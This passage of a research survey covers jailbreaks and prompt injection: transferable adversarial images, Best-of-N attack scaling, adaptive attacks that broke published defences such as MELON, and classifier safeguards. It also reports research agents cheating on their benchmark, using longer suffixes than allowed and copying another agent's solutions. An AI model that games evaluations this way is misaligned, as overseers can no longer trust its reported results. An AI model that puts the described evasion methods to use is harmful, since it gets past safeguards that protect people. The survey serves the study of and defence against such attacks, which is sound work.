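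These results support Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, but they are also compatible with Gupta and colleagues' idea of a shared input. The restricted picture contained shapes like letters, whereas the unrestricted one looked like noise. Cui and colleagues argue that models of many designs recognise such shapes because their developers train them to read text in pictures. If so, a restricted picture works partly because it contains shapes that all the models have learned to recognise.

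*Seeing No Evil* (2026) also reports some transfer to commercial models. Jailbreak images built on Qwen-VL succeeded on average 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 5.9% to 11.6% for an older method. All of these models are now old.

### Making a model see something else

Altered images transfer much better when the attacker only wants the model to misdescribe them. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

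Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, measured how often image attacks transfer to recent commercial models. They changed each picture's pixel values by at most 16 out of 255 so that several open image encoders would represent it almost like a chosen target picture. In August 2026, they tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five commercial models. The attack succeeded 55.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and averaged 66.7% across all five.

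They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture at 0.5 or higher, a fairly lenient threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) raised the threshold to 0.8 for a different attack and found success rates between 17.7% and 54.3% on six commercial models.

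Whether an attack transfers depends heavily on the method. On six slightly older commercial models, two earlier methods succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, while Jia and colleagues reached 75.0% with the same pairs of pictures. A researcher who had tried only the earlier methods might have concluded that such attacks don't transfer. The failures of 2024 may also reflect the methods tried, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable jailbreak pictures are impossible.

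These attacks show that a picture can carry an attack from one model to another, but jailbreak pictures found by an unrestricted search may still transfer less well than pictures that cause misidentification. A projector has to convey that a picture shows a dog, whatever vectors it uses to do so. If the image encoder encodes an altered panda as a dog, the projector will probably pass that mistake on, just as it passes on correct information. A jailbreak picture has to make the language model comply with a harmful request, and no developer trains a projector to produce that effect. An unrestricted search may therefore rely on vectors that produce it in only one model.

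The image encoders must still make similar mistakes, perhaps because they rely on some of the same non-robust features. In preliminary tests reported in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack on shopping agents succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, a widely used encoder, and 39% to 52% of the time on three others. Using two open vision-language models instead of one to build the attack raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 13–16% to 41%. Adding two more raised it only to 45%.

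### Models trained on pictures and text together

Gupta and colleagues note that most of the largest commercial models now learn from pictures and text together, as Chameleon did. Companies publish few details of these designs, but at least some of the models that Jia and colleagues fooled probably learned this way, so training on both together doesn't seem to stop attacks from making a model misdescribe a picture.

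It is much less clear whether jailbreak pictures transfer between such models. An explanation based on projectors can't apply to Chameleon, which has none. Gupta and colleagues suggest that different Chameleon models may still represent pictures differently internally, but they tested no models of this type. If two models convert a picture into the same tokens, they share that input just as they share text, so Gupta and colleagues' account would predict some transfer. Chameleon-30B couldn't be used to test that prediction because it was too hard to jailbreak, even with text. A better test would use two models that share image tokens and are about equally easy to jailbreak with text. It would also use pictures that still jailbreak the model they were made for when the approximation is removed.

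## How success changes with the attacker's effort, model size and reasoning

Most of the success rates so far describe one attack at one level of effort. An attacker can usually succeed more often by making more attempts or searching for longer, while a developer can respond with a larger model or one that reasons for longer before it answers. Researchers have measured how much each of these changes affects the success rate.

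### Ten thousand variations of one request

The simplest way to put more effort into a jailbreak is to keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this for 159 harmful requests. They randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of each request, sent it to a model, and repeated this with new changes until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. The attack needs only black-box access and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

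Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests (one of the 159) when asked once in plain words, 41% within 100 varied attempts, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 50%. All three were leading models in 2024. The researchers read every reply that their automatic judge counted as a success. This check matters with so many attempts, because a judge that wrongly counts one reply in a thousand as a success will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000.

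As the number of attempts $N$ grew, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

The left side is 0 when every request gets an answer, and it is close to the failure rate when few requests fail. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that $a$ is about 3.2 and $b$ about 0.28, using natural logarithms. With these values, making 100 times as many attempts divides the left side by 3.6, and a million attempts would bring the success rate to about 93%.

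Hughes and colleagues found that $b$ was similar for many models while $a$ varied considerably. A more resistant model therefore mostly required more attempts for the same result. If $b$ is 0.28, doubling $a$ multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 12.

The researchers also used the formula to predict the success rate after 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

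### Why the average follows a power law

If a request has a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, the chance that $N$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^N$. This falls exponentially, so the slower decline of a power law is surprising. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that the chance of failure did fall exponentially for each request. The power law appeared only when they averaged over requests.

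A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose half of all requests succeed on 10% of attempts, a quarter on 1%, an eighth on 0.1%, and so on.

| Attempts | Failure rate for a request with a 1% chance | Average failure rate for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 64.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 8.2% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts succeeds on roughly one more group of requests, which halves the average failure rate. This is a power law with an exponent of $\log_{10} 2$, or about 0.30, close to the value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every request instead had the average 5.3% chance of being answered on each attempt, fewer than 1% would still be unanswered after 100 attempts.

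Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ for large $N$ if and only if the density of requests with a very small chance $p$ is proportional to

$$p^{\,b-1}$$

A small $b$ means that many requests have a tiny chance of success, so the average improves slowly. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to this model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

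The proof also lets researchers forecast with less compute, by estimating how the chance of success on a single attempt varies between requests and calculating the curve from that. In tests on artificial data, where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the right exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the average.

Both methods depend on the requests researchers know least about. A request that has failed 1,000 times might have a one in 5,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt, or no chance. If some requests have no chance, the success rate will level off below 100%, whatever the power law predicts. Hughes and colleagues suggest that enough attempts might jailbreak a model on any request, but 10,000 attempts can't establish that.

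*Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth when $N$ is large enough, and the paper attributes this change to the limited number of requests in the tests. As $N$ grows, eventually only the hardest few requests in any finite list still fail, and the average then changes as their success rates do. The power law is probably best treated as a good description of the middle of the curve, and extending it far beyond the data is risky.

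### When another attempt really helps

Making more attempts helps an attacker only if the attempts can turn out differently. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), this requires some randomness in the prompt, the model or its defences. Hughes and colleagues found hardly any gain from sending the same request 500 times with the randomness in the model's choice of tokens turned off.

With the randomness on, repeating the plain request worked to some extent, but varying it worked far better. After 500 attempts, the varied requests had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often, depending on the model. The particular changes that succeeded were nothing special, since a successful prompt got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again. They conclude that the attack works mainly because it adds variety to the input, which gives the model many more chances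 to make an uncharacteristic choice.

An attacker can also put the extra effort into a single prompt. The effect of many-shot jailbreaking, described by Anil and colleagues in 2024, grows as a power law in the number of examples in the prompt. Attackers can combine these examples with repeated attempts. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random changes alone, but only 274 when they added the examples. The examples seem to raise the chance of success on each attempt, so fewer requests still fail after many attempts.

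### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues tested whether larger models resist attacks better simply because they understand more. They attacked models of different sizes on several tasks, including spam detection. Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others.

Size did help once the researchers used adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, and what they learned often carried over better to a kind of attack they hadn't been trained on. But each example takes more computing power to process in a larger model, and the larger models needed more in total for the same gain in robustness.

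Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' spending. They asked how much more computing power an attacker needs to keep his success rate constant when the defender doubles the amount spent on adversarial training. For the sizes they studied, the answer was less than double. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker's spending has to grow only as the square root of the defender's:

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,0.5}$$

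After ten doublings, the defender spends 1,024 times as much as at the start and the attacker only 32 times as much, so the attacker gains if both sides double their spending.

This advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model with adversarial training could eventually take more resources than defending it. But the comparison measures growth in each side's use of resources, so it doesn't show which side uses more in total. For example, a developer trains a model once against all attackers, while an attacker may have to repeat the search for every new request unless they find a universal attack.

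Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so researchers have to compare those models by ability instead. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with the success rates of attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

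A model's greater ability can help the attacker, as it does with ciphers. AISI points out that a capable model may understand a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not. It concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company has put into them.

### Longer reasoning

A developer can also use more computing power when the model answers, which for a reasoning model means letting it write out more of its working. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the first reasoning models. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attempts fell towards zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks or told them which attack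 to expect.

They also report important exceptions, in which more reasoning didn't help, and new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. Even when the success rate per attempt falls towards zero, a patient attacker may still succeed by trying many times. If longer reasoning lowers the chance of success from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, the attacker needs about 693 attempts instead of 69 for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The developer also has to pay for the extra reasoning on harmless requests, because the model can't identify attacks in advance.

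*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesises that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. A model has to recognise what is in the input before it can reason about which rule applies. As the hypothesis predicts, extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, and differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. The paper suggests that even light fine-tuning on attacked inputs could increase the benefit of extra reasoning. The hypothesis would fit the OpenAI results if o1-preview and o1-mini were already fairly robust, even though they had no special training for the attacks in the tests.

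A more serious limit is that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the attacker not seeing it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that forcing smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi-reasoning, to reason for longer also made them more robust when the attacker saw only the final answer. But when the attacker could also read the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

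The detective-novel chatbot shows why this could happen. While it considers whether to reveal the murderer, it may write the butler's name in its notes and then politely refuse to answer. A reader who can see the notes has what he wanted. If every token of reasoning has a chance $q$ of giving the secret away, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a leak over $T$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-q)^T$$

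If each token independently has a chance $q = 0.0001$ of being a slip, the chance of at least one slip is about 10% after 1,000 tokens and 63% after 10,000. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts, with each token the model generates counting as one attempt. Real tokens aren't independent, but a longer text has more places for a slip.

Hiding the reasoning addresses leaks of this kind but not other weaknesses of reasoning models, such as being fooled by forged reasoning and irrelevant remarks. Reasoning models can also attack other models, much as the attacking model does in PAIR. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) studies such attacks.

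### Agents that design attack algorithms

In attacks like PAIR, the attacking model writes the harmful prompts itself. *Claudini* (2026) instead describes AI agents that write the programs that search for attacks, which researchers such as Zou and colleagues previously wrote themselves. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent on a computer cluster.

The agent started with the code and results of 33 published methods, most of them derived from GCG, and a script that tested any new method with a fixed amount of computing power. It read the earlier results, proposed and programmed a new method, ran the test, and used the outcome to plan the next version. It could repeat this for a hundred or more versions with little human involvement.

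The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether messages break a safety policy. The agent developed its methods using only one harmful request. The researchers then tried them on 40 other requests, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 47.5% of these requests past the model, while the best methods from two separate runs of the agent got 75% and 80% past it.

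Those two figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the most successful version from each run by its results on the same 40 requests. But they also picked the best of 33 published methods, and the gap of 13 requests is probably too large for this selection to explain fully.

In the second experiment, the agent developed methods on a task with no harmful content, which was to find short inputs that would make three small open models produce random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used the methods, unchanged, for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The planted text had to make the model output one particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best published method succeeded on 82%, even after an automatic tuning program had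 adjusted its settings.

This is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the first experiment, since the agent had never worked with the target model or with prompt injection. But both experiments required white-box access, so they don't show that an agent could do the same to a closed model. Making a model print a fixed word is also easier than making it carry out a task that is useful to the attacker.

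The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. They had few original ideas, and those were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 on the random sequences when it started with the full collection of methods, but only 2.12 when it started with GCG alone (lower is better). Kimi K2.6, an open model, did about as well as Opus 4.6, so the ability isn't limited to closed models.

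Some of the agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude started using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and trying many random starting points until one happened to score well. Its reported results improved, but its methods worked no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that solved the random-sequence task without improving the search, and in another run it looked at the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same computers. Such cheating is one reason to test an agent's methods on requests it has never had access to, as the researchers did.

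*Claudini* presents its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. That seems reasonable, since the agents could learn only from complete test runs, while a human researcher can stop a run halfway and examine what is going wrong. If an agent can improve an attack overnight, the hours a human expert needs become a less complete measure of how hard a model is to break.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

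AISI measures how well companies protect their models mainly by the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak must work reliably across a category of forbidden requests and get answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By the end of 2025, the experts had found one for every system they had tested.

The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose sharply for some models. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, they took 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI links such progress to better safety training, added monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

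The comparison needs care because the experts found and used an already public weakness in the earlier system, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. The 7 hours are therefore the time it took to discover the attack. Someone who obtained the finished jailbreak could probably use it within minutes, until the company fixed the weakness. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

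The improvement was also uneven. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He said the time also varied between providers, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours for their latest models. Open models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, partly because anyone who has the weights can switch off the additional safeguards.

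Automation has since made expert time harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues later tested it on Claude. Developers use automated searches too. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reports that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years on a single A100 chip.

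AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 Sol's launch, some of them within hours. This finding comes from OpenAI's system card, as described in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent. The jailbreaks kept working during long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and seemed not to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported.

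Penligent has a commercial interest in such risks, but the findings it describes come from an OpenAI document and are unfavorable to OpenAI. They can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to jailbreak than the system that took 7 hours in 2025, because the 2025 tests covered biological misuse and the newer ones covered cyberattacks.

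## What defences show about the weakness, and whether it can be removed

Defences are based on assumptions about why attacks work. If jailbreaks succeed because safety training covered too few cases, training on more attacks should stop them. If a model represents a request as harmful but complies anyway, a detector that reads the model's activations should catch the request. When a defence fails, that can count against the explanation behind it, but success is only weak evidence for the explanation until someone has tried hard to break the defence.

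### Twelve defences tested again

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had tested the defences with lists of known attacks or with general methods such as GCG that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well each worked, and used the best to propose better ones. In different versions, the proposals came from gradients, from a language model trained by reinforcement learning, or from a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising texts. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

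| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful activations | 100% |
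| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its commands | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

AgentDojo is a test for agents that use tools. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of its ready-made attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. Results for different defences aren't comparable, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original test.

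Attacks on the MELON defence show how an adaptive attack differs from an ordinary one. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent issues the same command both times, the command probably came from planted text, since the second run didn't include the user's request. Without any information about how MELON worked, the attacking model's search succeeded 76% of the time, because some planted texts worked only in the normal run. With that information, the model wrote text telling the agent to ignore the planted command if it was only summarising.

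On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. That compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker with plenty of computing power can break the defences, but they didn't measure how little would have been enough.

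### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

A test with a fixed list and a test with an adaptive attacker measure different things:

$$\text{fixed list: } \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\,[\text{success}(a)] \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: } \max_{a \in A}\; \text{success}(a)$$

Here $D$ is the set of attacks the researchers happened to have, and $A$ is everything an attacker could write. A defence can bring the average success rate over $D$ down to 1% and leave the maximum over $A$ at 100%. Even blind guessing closes much of the gap, because small chances of success add up over many attempts. A search that learns from its failures should need fewer attempts.

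The lists of attacks in public tests are also short, and developers often build their defences using similar attacks. In most of machine learning, a model that has partly memorised its examples is still somewhat useful, but an attacker looks for exactly the cases that the examples left out. Nasr and colleagues report that the defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

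Image researchers had learned to test against adaptive attacks years earlier, and their attacks were more reliable than any available for text. A gradient search that takes little compute breaks most defences for image classifiers, so a defence that survives it has passed a meaningful test. When GCG fails against a text defence, the reason may simply be that GCG is a poor search. Experiments can't prove a defence secure in either field, and the best evidence they can give is that people tried hard to break it and reported failure.

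### Training on attacks

StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of prompt injection, on the assumption that the model obeys planted text because it has seen too few such examples. The attacks that defeated this kind of training mostly imitated system messages. That fits Ye and colleagues' account that a model judges who is speaking largely from the style of the text. If the training had taught the models to track where text came from, imitation should have worked less well.

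The failure doesn't show that training on attacks is useless, because much depends on how developers choose the examples. The kind of adversarial training that has lasted in image research solves two problems at once:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

At every stage of training, the developer searches for the change $\delta$ to a picture that most increases the error $J$ of the network with its current weights $\theta$, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. Collecting the changes before training takes much less computation, but the network learns to resist little beyond those changes. According to Nasr and colleagues, only repeating the search throughout training has given meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of change included in the search.

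Both parts of the formula are hard to apply to text. The inner search is slow and unreliable, and nobody knows what to put in $\Delta$, because attacks on chat models have no size limit. Guo and colleagues came closer to the formula when they trained GPT-5 Mini against a model that kept generating new attacks, but people could still attack the trained model successfully. The experiments are evidence against the idea that a modest collection of examples will fill the gaps, but they don't rule out that a much better search would.

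### Altering activations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) works on the model's activations instead of its first words. The idea is that a model about to write something harmful passes through recognisable internal states, however the attacker worded the request. Training pushes the activations on harmful text away from where they used to be and holds the others in place. In simplified form, with $\mathbf{h}$ for the old activations and $\mathbf{h}'$ for the new, it minimises

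$$\underbrace{\max\big(0, \cos(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{h})\big)}_{\text{on harmful text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h}\|}_{\text{on harmless text}}$$

The training loss on harmful text reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, so the model can't coherently continue what it was writing. This should help against the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues found, because it can take effect in the middle of an answer. The researchers tested this by starting a harmful reply for Llama 3 8B and comparing its activations with and without the training. The activations changed as intended, clearly enough for a probe to detect the change and stop the reply.

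*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a third-party evaluation, warned within weeks that the defence's robustness might be overestimated. It mentioned that people had bypassed the defence by hand, with changes as simple as adding spaces to the harmful text. Nasr and colleagues then reached a 100% success rate with their reinforcement-learning attack.

They treat circuit breakers as another case of training on a fixed set, which seems fair, since the method learns which states to disrupt from a set of harmful examples. But they measured only the replies, so it is unclear whether the successful attacks kept the model out of the disrupted states or led it through them and out again. If the attacks kept it out, harmful answers don't all share one recognisable internal state, which would fit the evidence for several refusal directions. Recording the activations during the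 successful attacks could settle this.

A more recent defence gives some support to the idea that attacks have something in common inside a model. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken. When trained only on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, it still rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding hand-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes to the training raised this only to 96.6%. Apparently the training didn't need to include an attack to counter it, as one would expect if jailbroken models still detect the harm. Reducing the attention that nonsense suffixes capture has also blocked many attacks. Both versions of AttentionSwitch wrongly refused about 10% of harmless requests on a test designed to provoke such refusals. The attacks also came from known families, and Nasr and colleagues' results show that such figures can be poor evidence that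 a defence works.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also put separate classifiers around the model to screen its inputs and outputs. They don't need to know why the model complies, but this approach assumes that a harmful exchange is easier to recognise than to prevent. Nasr and colleagues broke four such classifiers, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. However, at least three of the four were small models, and the attacker could see their confidence scores. The classifiers also had to detect prompt injections, which often contain nothing harmful. For example, a planted note saying that company policy requires the agent to delete a certain file looks like any other office message.

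Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a much larger effort at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate requests and answers for each kind. They translated these, rephrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The output classifier reassesses the answer at every token, so it can cut the answer off partway through.

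An early version of the classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet while 183 active participants attacked it for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained one, even though an answer counted if it gave at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But this version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

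Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the project, reports that a revised version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The company then let the public attack the system for a week, and 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to break it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

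Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trace many of the remaining breaks to having one classifier read the request and another read the answer. An attacker could scatter a question in harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that only someone who had read the request could understand. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. To reduce computation, they then had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, the small classifier is a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running a separate small language model.

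| System | Serious breaks found | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Extra computing (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

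A break counted as serious if the model answered more than five of the eight questions in at least half the usual detail. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious break took 30 hours to find.

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks. If the final system were no more robust than the first, 198,000 attempts would still turn up one break or none about 12% of the time. The models being protected and the questions also changed between tests. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the third system's official test, but outside experts with automated tools found some with substantial effort. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 points, but the drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in its own rerun of the older design.

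On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. So the guarded model's own activations contained most of what a detector needs. This agrees with the experiments on small open models in which signs of harm survived an attack. However, the probe may partly respond to a request's subject matter, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

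### What layers add

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of defence contributed, using a sample of the prompts that participants had written. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier as well, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Safety training contributed little because most of the participants were skilled at getting round it. The rate was low even without safety training because many participants had changed their questions into less harmful ones to get past the classifiers.

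Layers help even when each of them is weak, because one text has to get past them all. Suppose a jailbreak has a 50% chance of working on the model and a 5% chance of passing each of two classifiers. If the chances are independent, all three happen together with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.00125$$

The attacker needs about 800 attempts on average instead of two, although the model itself is as easy to jailbreak as before. Real layers fail together more often than this calculation assumes, since a good cipher may fool both classifiers. That is one reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that this combination made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did.

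The layers also impose conflicting requirements on an attacker, whose text must be unintelligible to the classifier but clear enough for the model to answer well. Two attacks that split and disguised the request reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But this conflict isn't inevitable, since Zhu and colleagues found that Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past such filters with almost no loss of accuracy.

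Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors didn't stop their attacks, and they call detectors useful but limited. Anthropic's results don't contradict this. Its classifiers are larger and look for dangerous content rather than planted instructions. People broke them too, but much more slowly.

### The argument from long prompts

Some researchers argue that no amount of engineering can remove the weakness. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start by writing the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved one:

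$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ small, but the prompt changes the weights. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad part against the good part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

A sentence that the bad part would be likelier to write raises these odds. If each such sentence adds at least $\beta$ to their logarithm on average, a prompt made of them eventually outweighs any starting value of $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of sentences needed to bring the model's behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's is

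$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\Big)$$

Experiments with Llama models give estimates of 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. If $\ln(1/\alpha) = 18$, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker needs only five sentences, even though $\alpha$ is about one in 66 million. Making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller adds 1.4 sentences, as does sampling 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one. A protective system prompt makes the attacker write more, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

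In their main test, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, had it write sentences, and fed these to the original model. The original became disagreeable too after about three sentences. The copy only stands in for $\mathbb{P}_-$, since nobody knows how to extract such a part from a real model.

The result requires that a behaviour have a non-zero probability before it can be elicited, but this condition excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. The proof depends far more on two other assumptions: that the bad part of the model stays bad after every possible prompt, and that it stays distinguishable from the good part sentence after sentence. A real model may not divide up this way. Qi and colleagues trained a model to break off harmful answers and refuse, so for that model a harmful opening is no longer a sure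 sign that more harm will follow.

The theorem also covers only the model, not any classifier around it. A prompt full of badly behaved sentences should be easy for an input classifier to spot. A disagreeable manner is also easier to bring out than a correct answer to a difficult technical question. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail in theory, and that methods that steer the model while it runs may be needed.

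### The argument from cryptography

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address the classifiers instead. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads the prompt and runs significantly faster than the model it guards. It uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of hiding a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the standard design, the solver must calculate

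$$x^{2^t} \bmod N, \qquad N = pq$$

by squaring $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the last. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes $p$ and $q$ and can take a shortcut.

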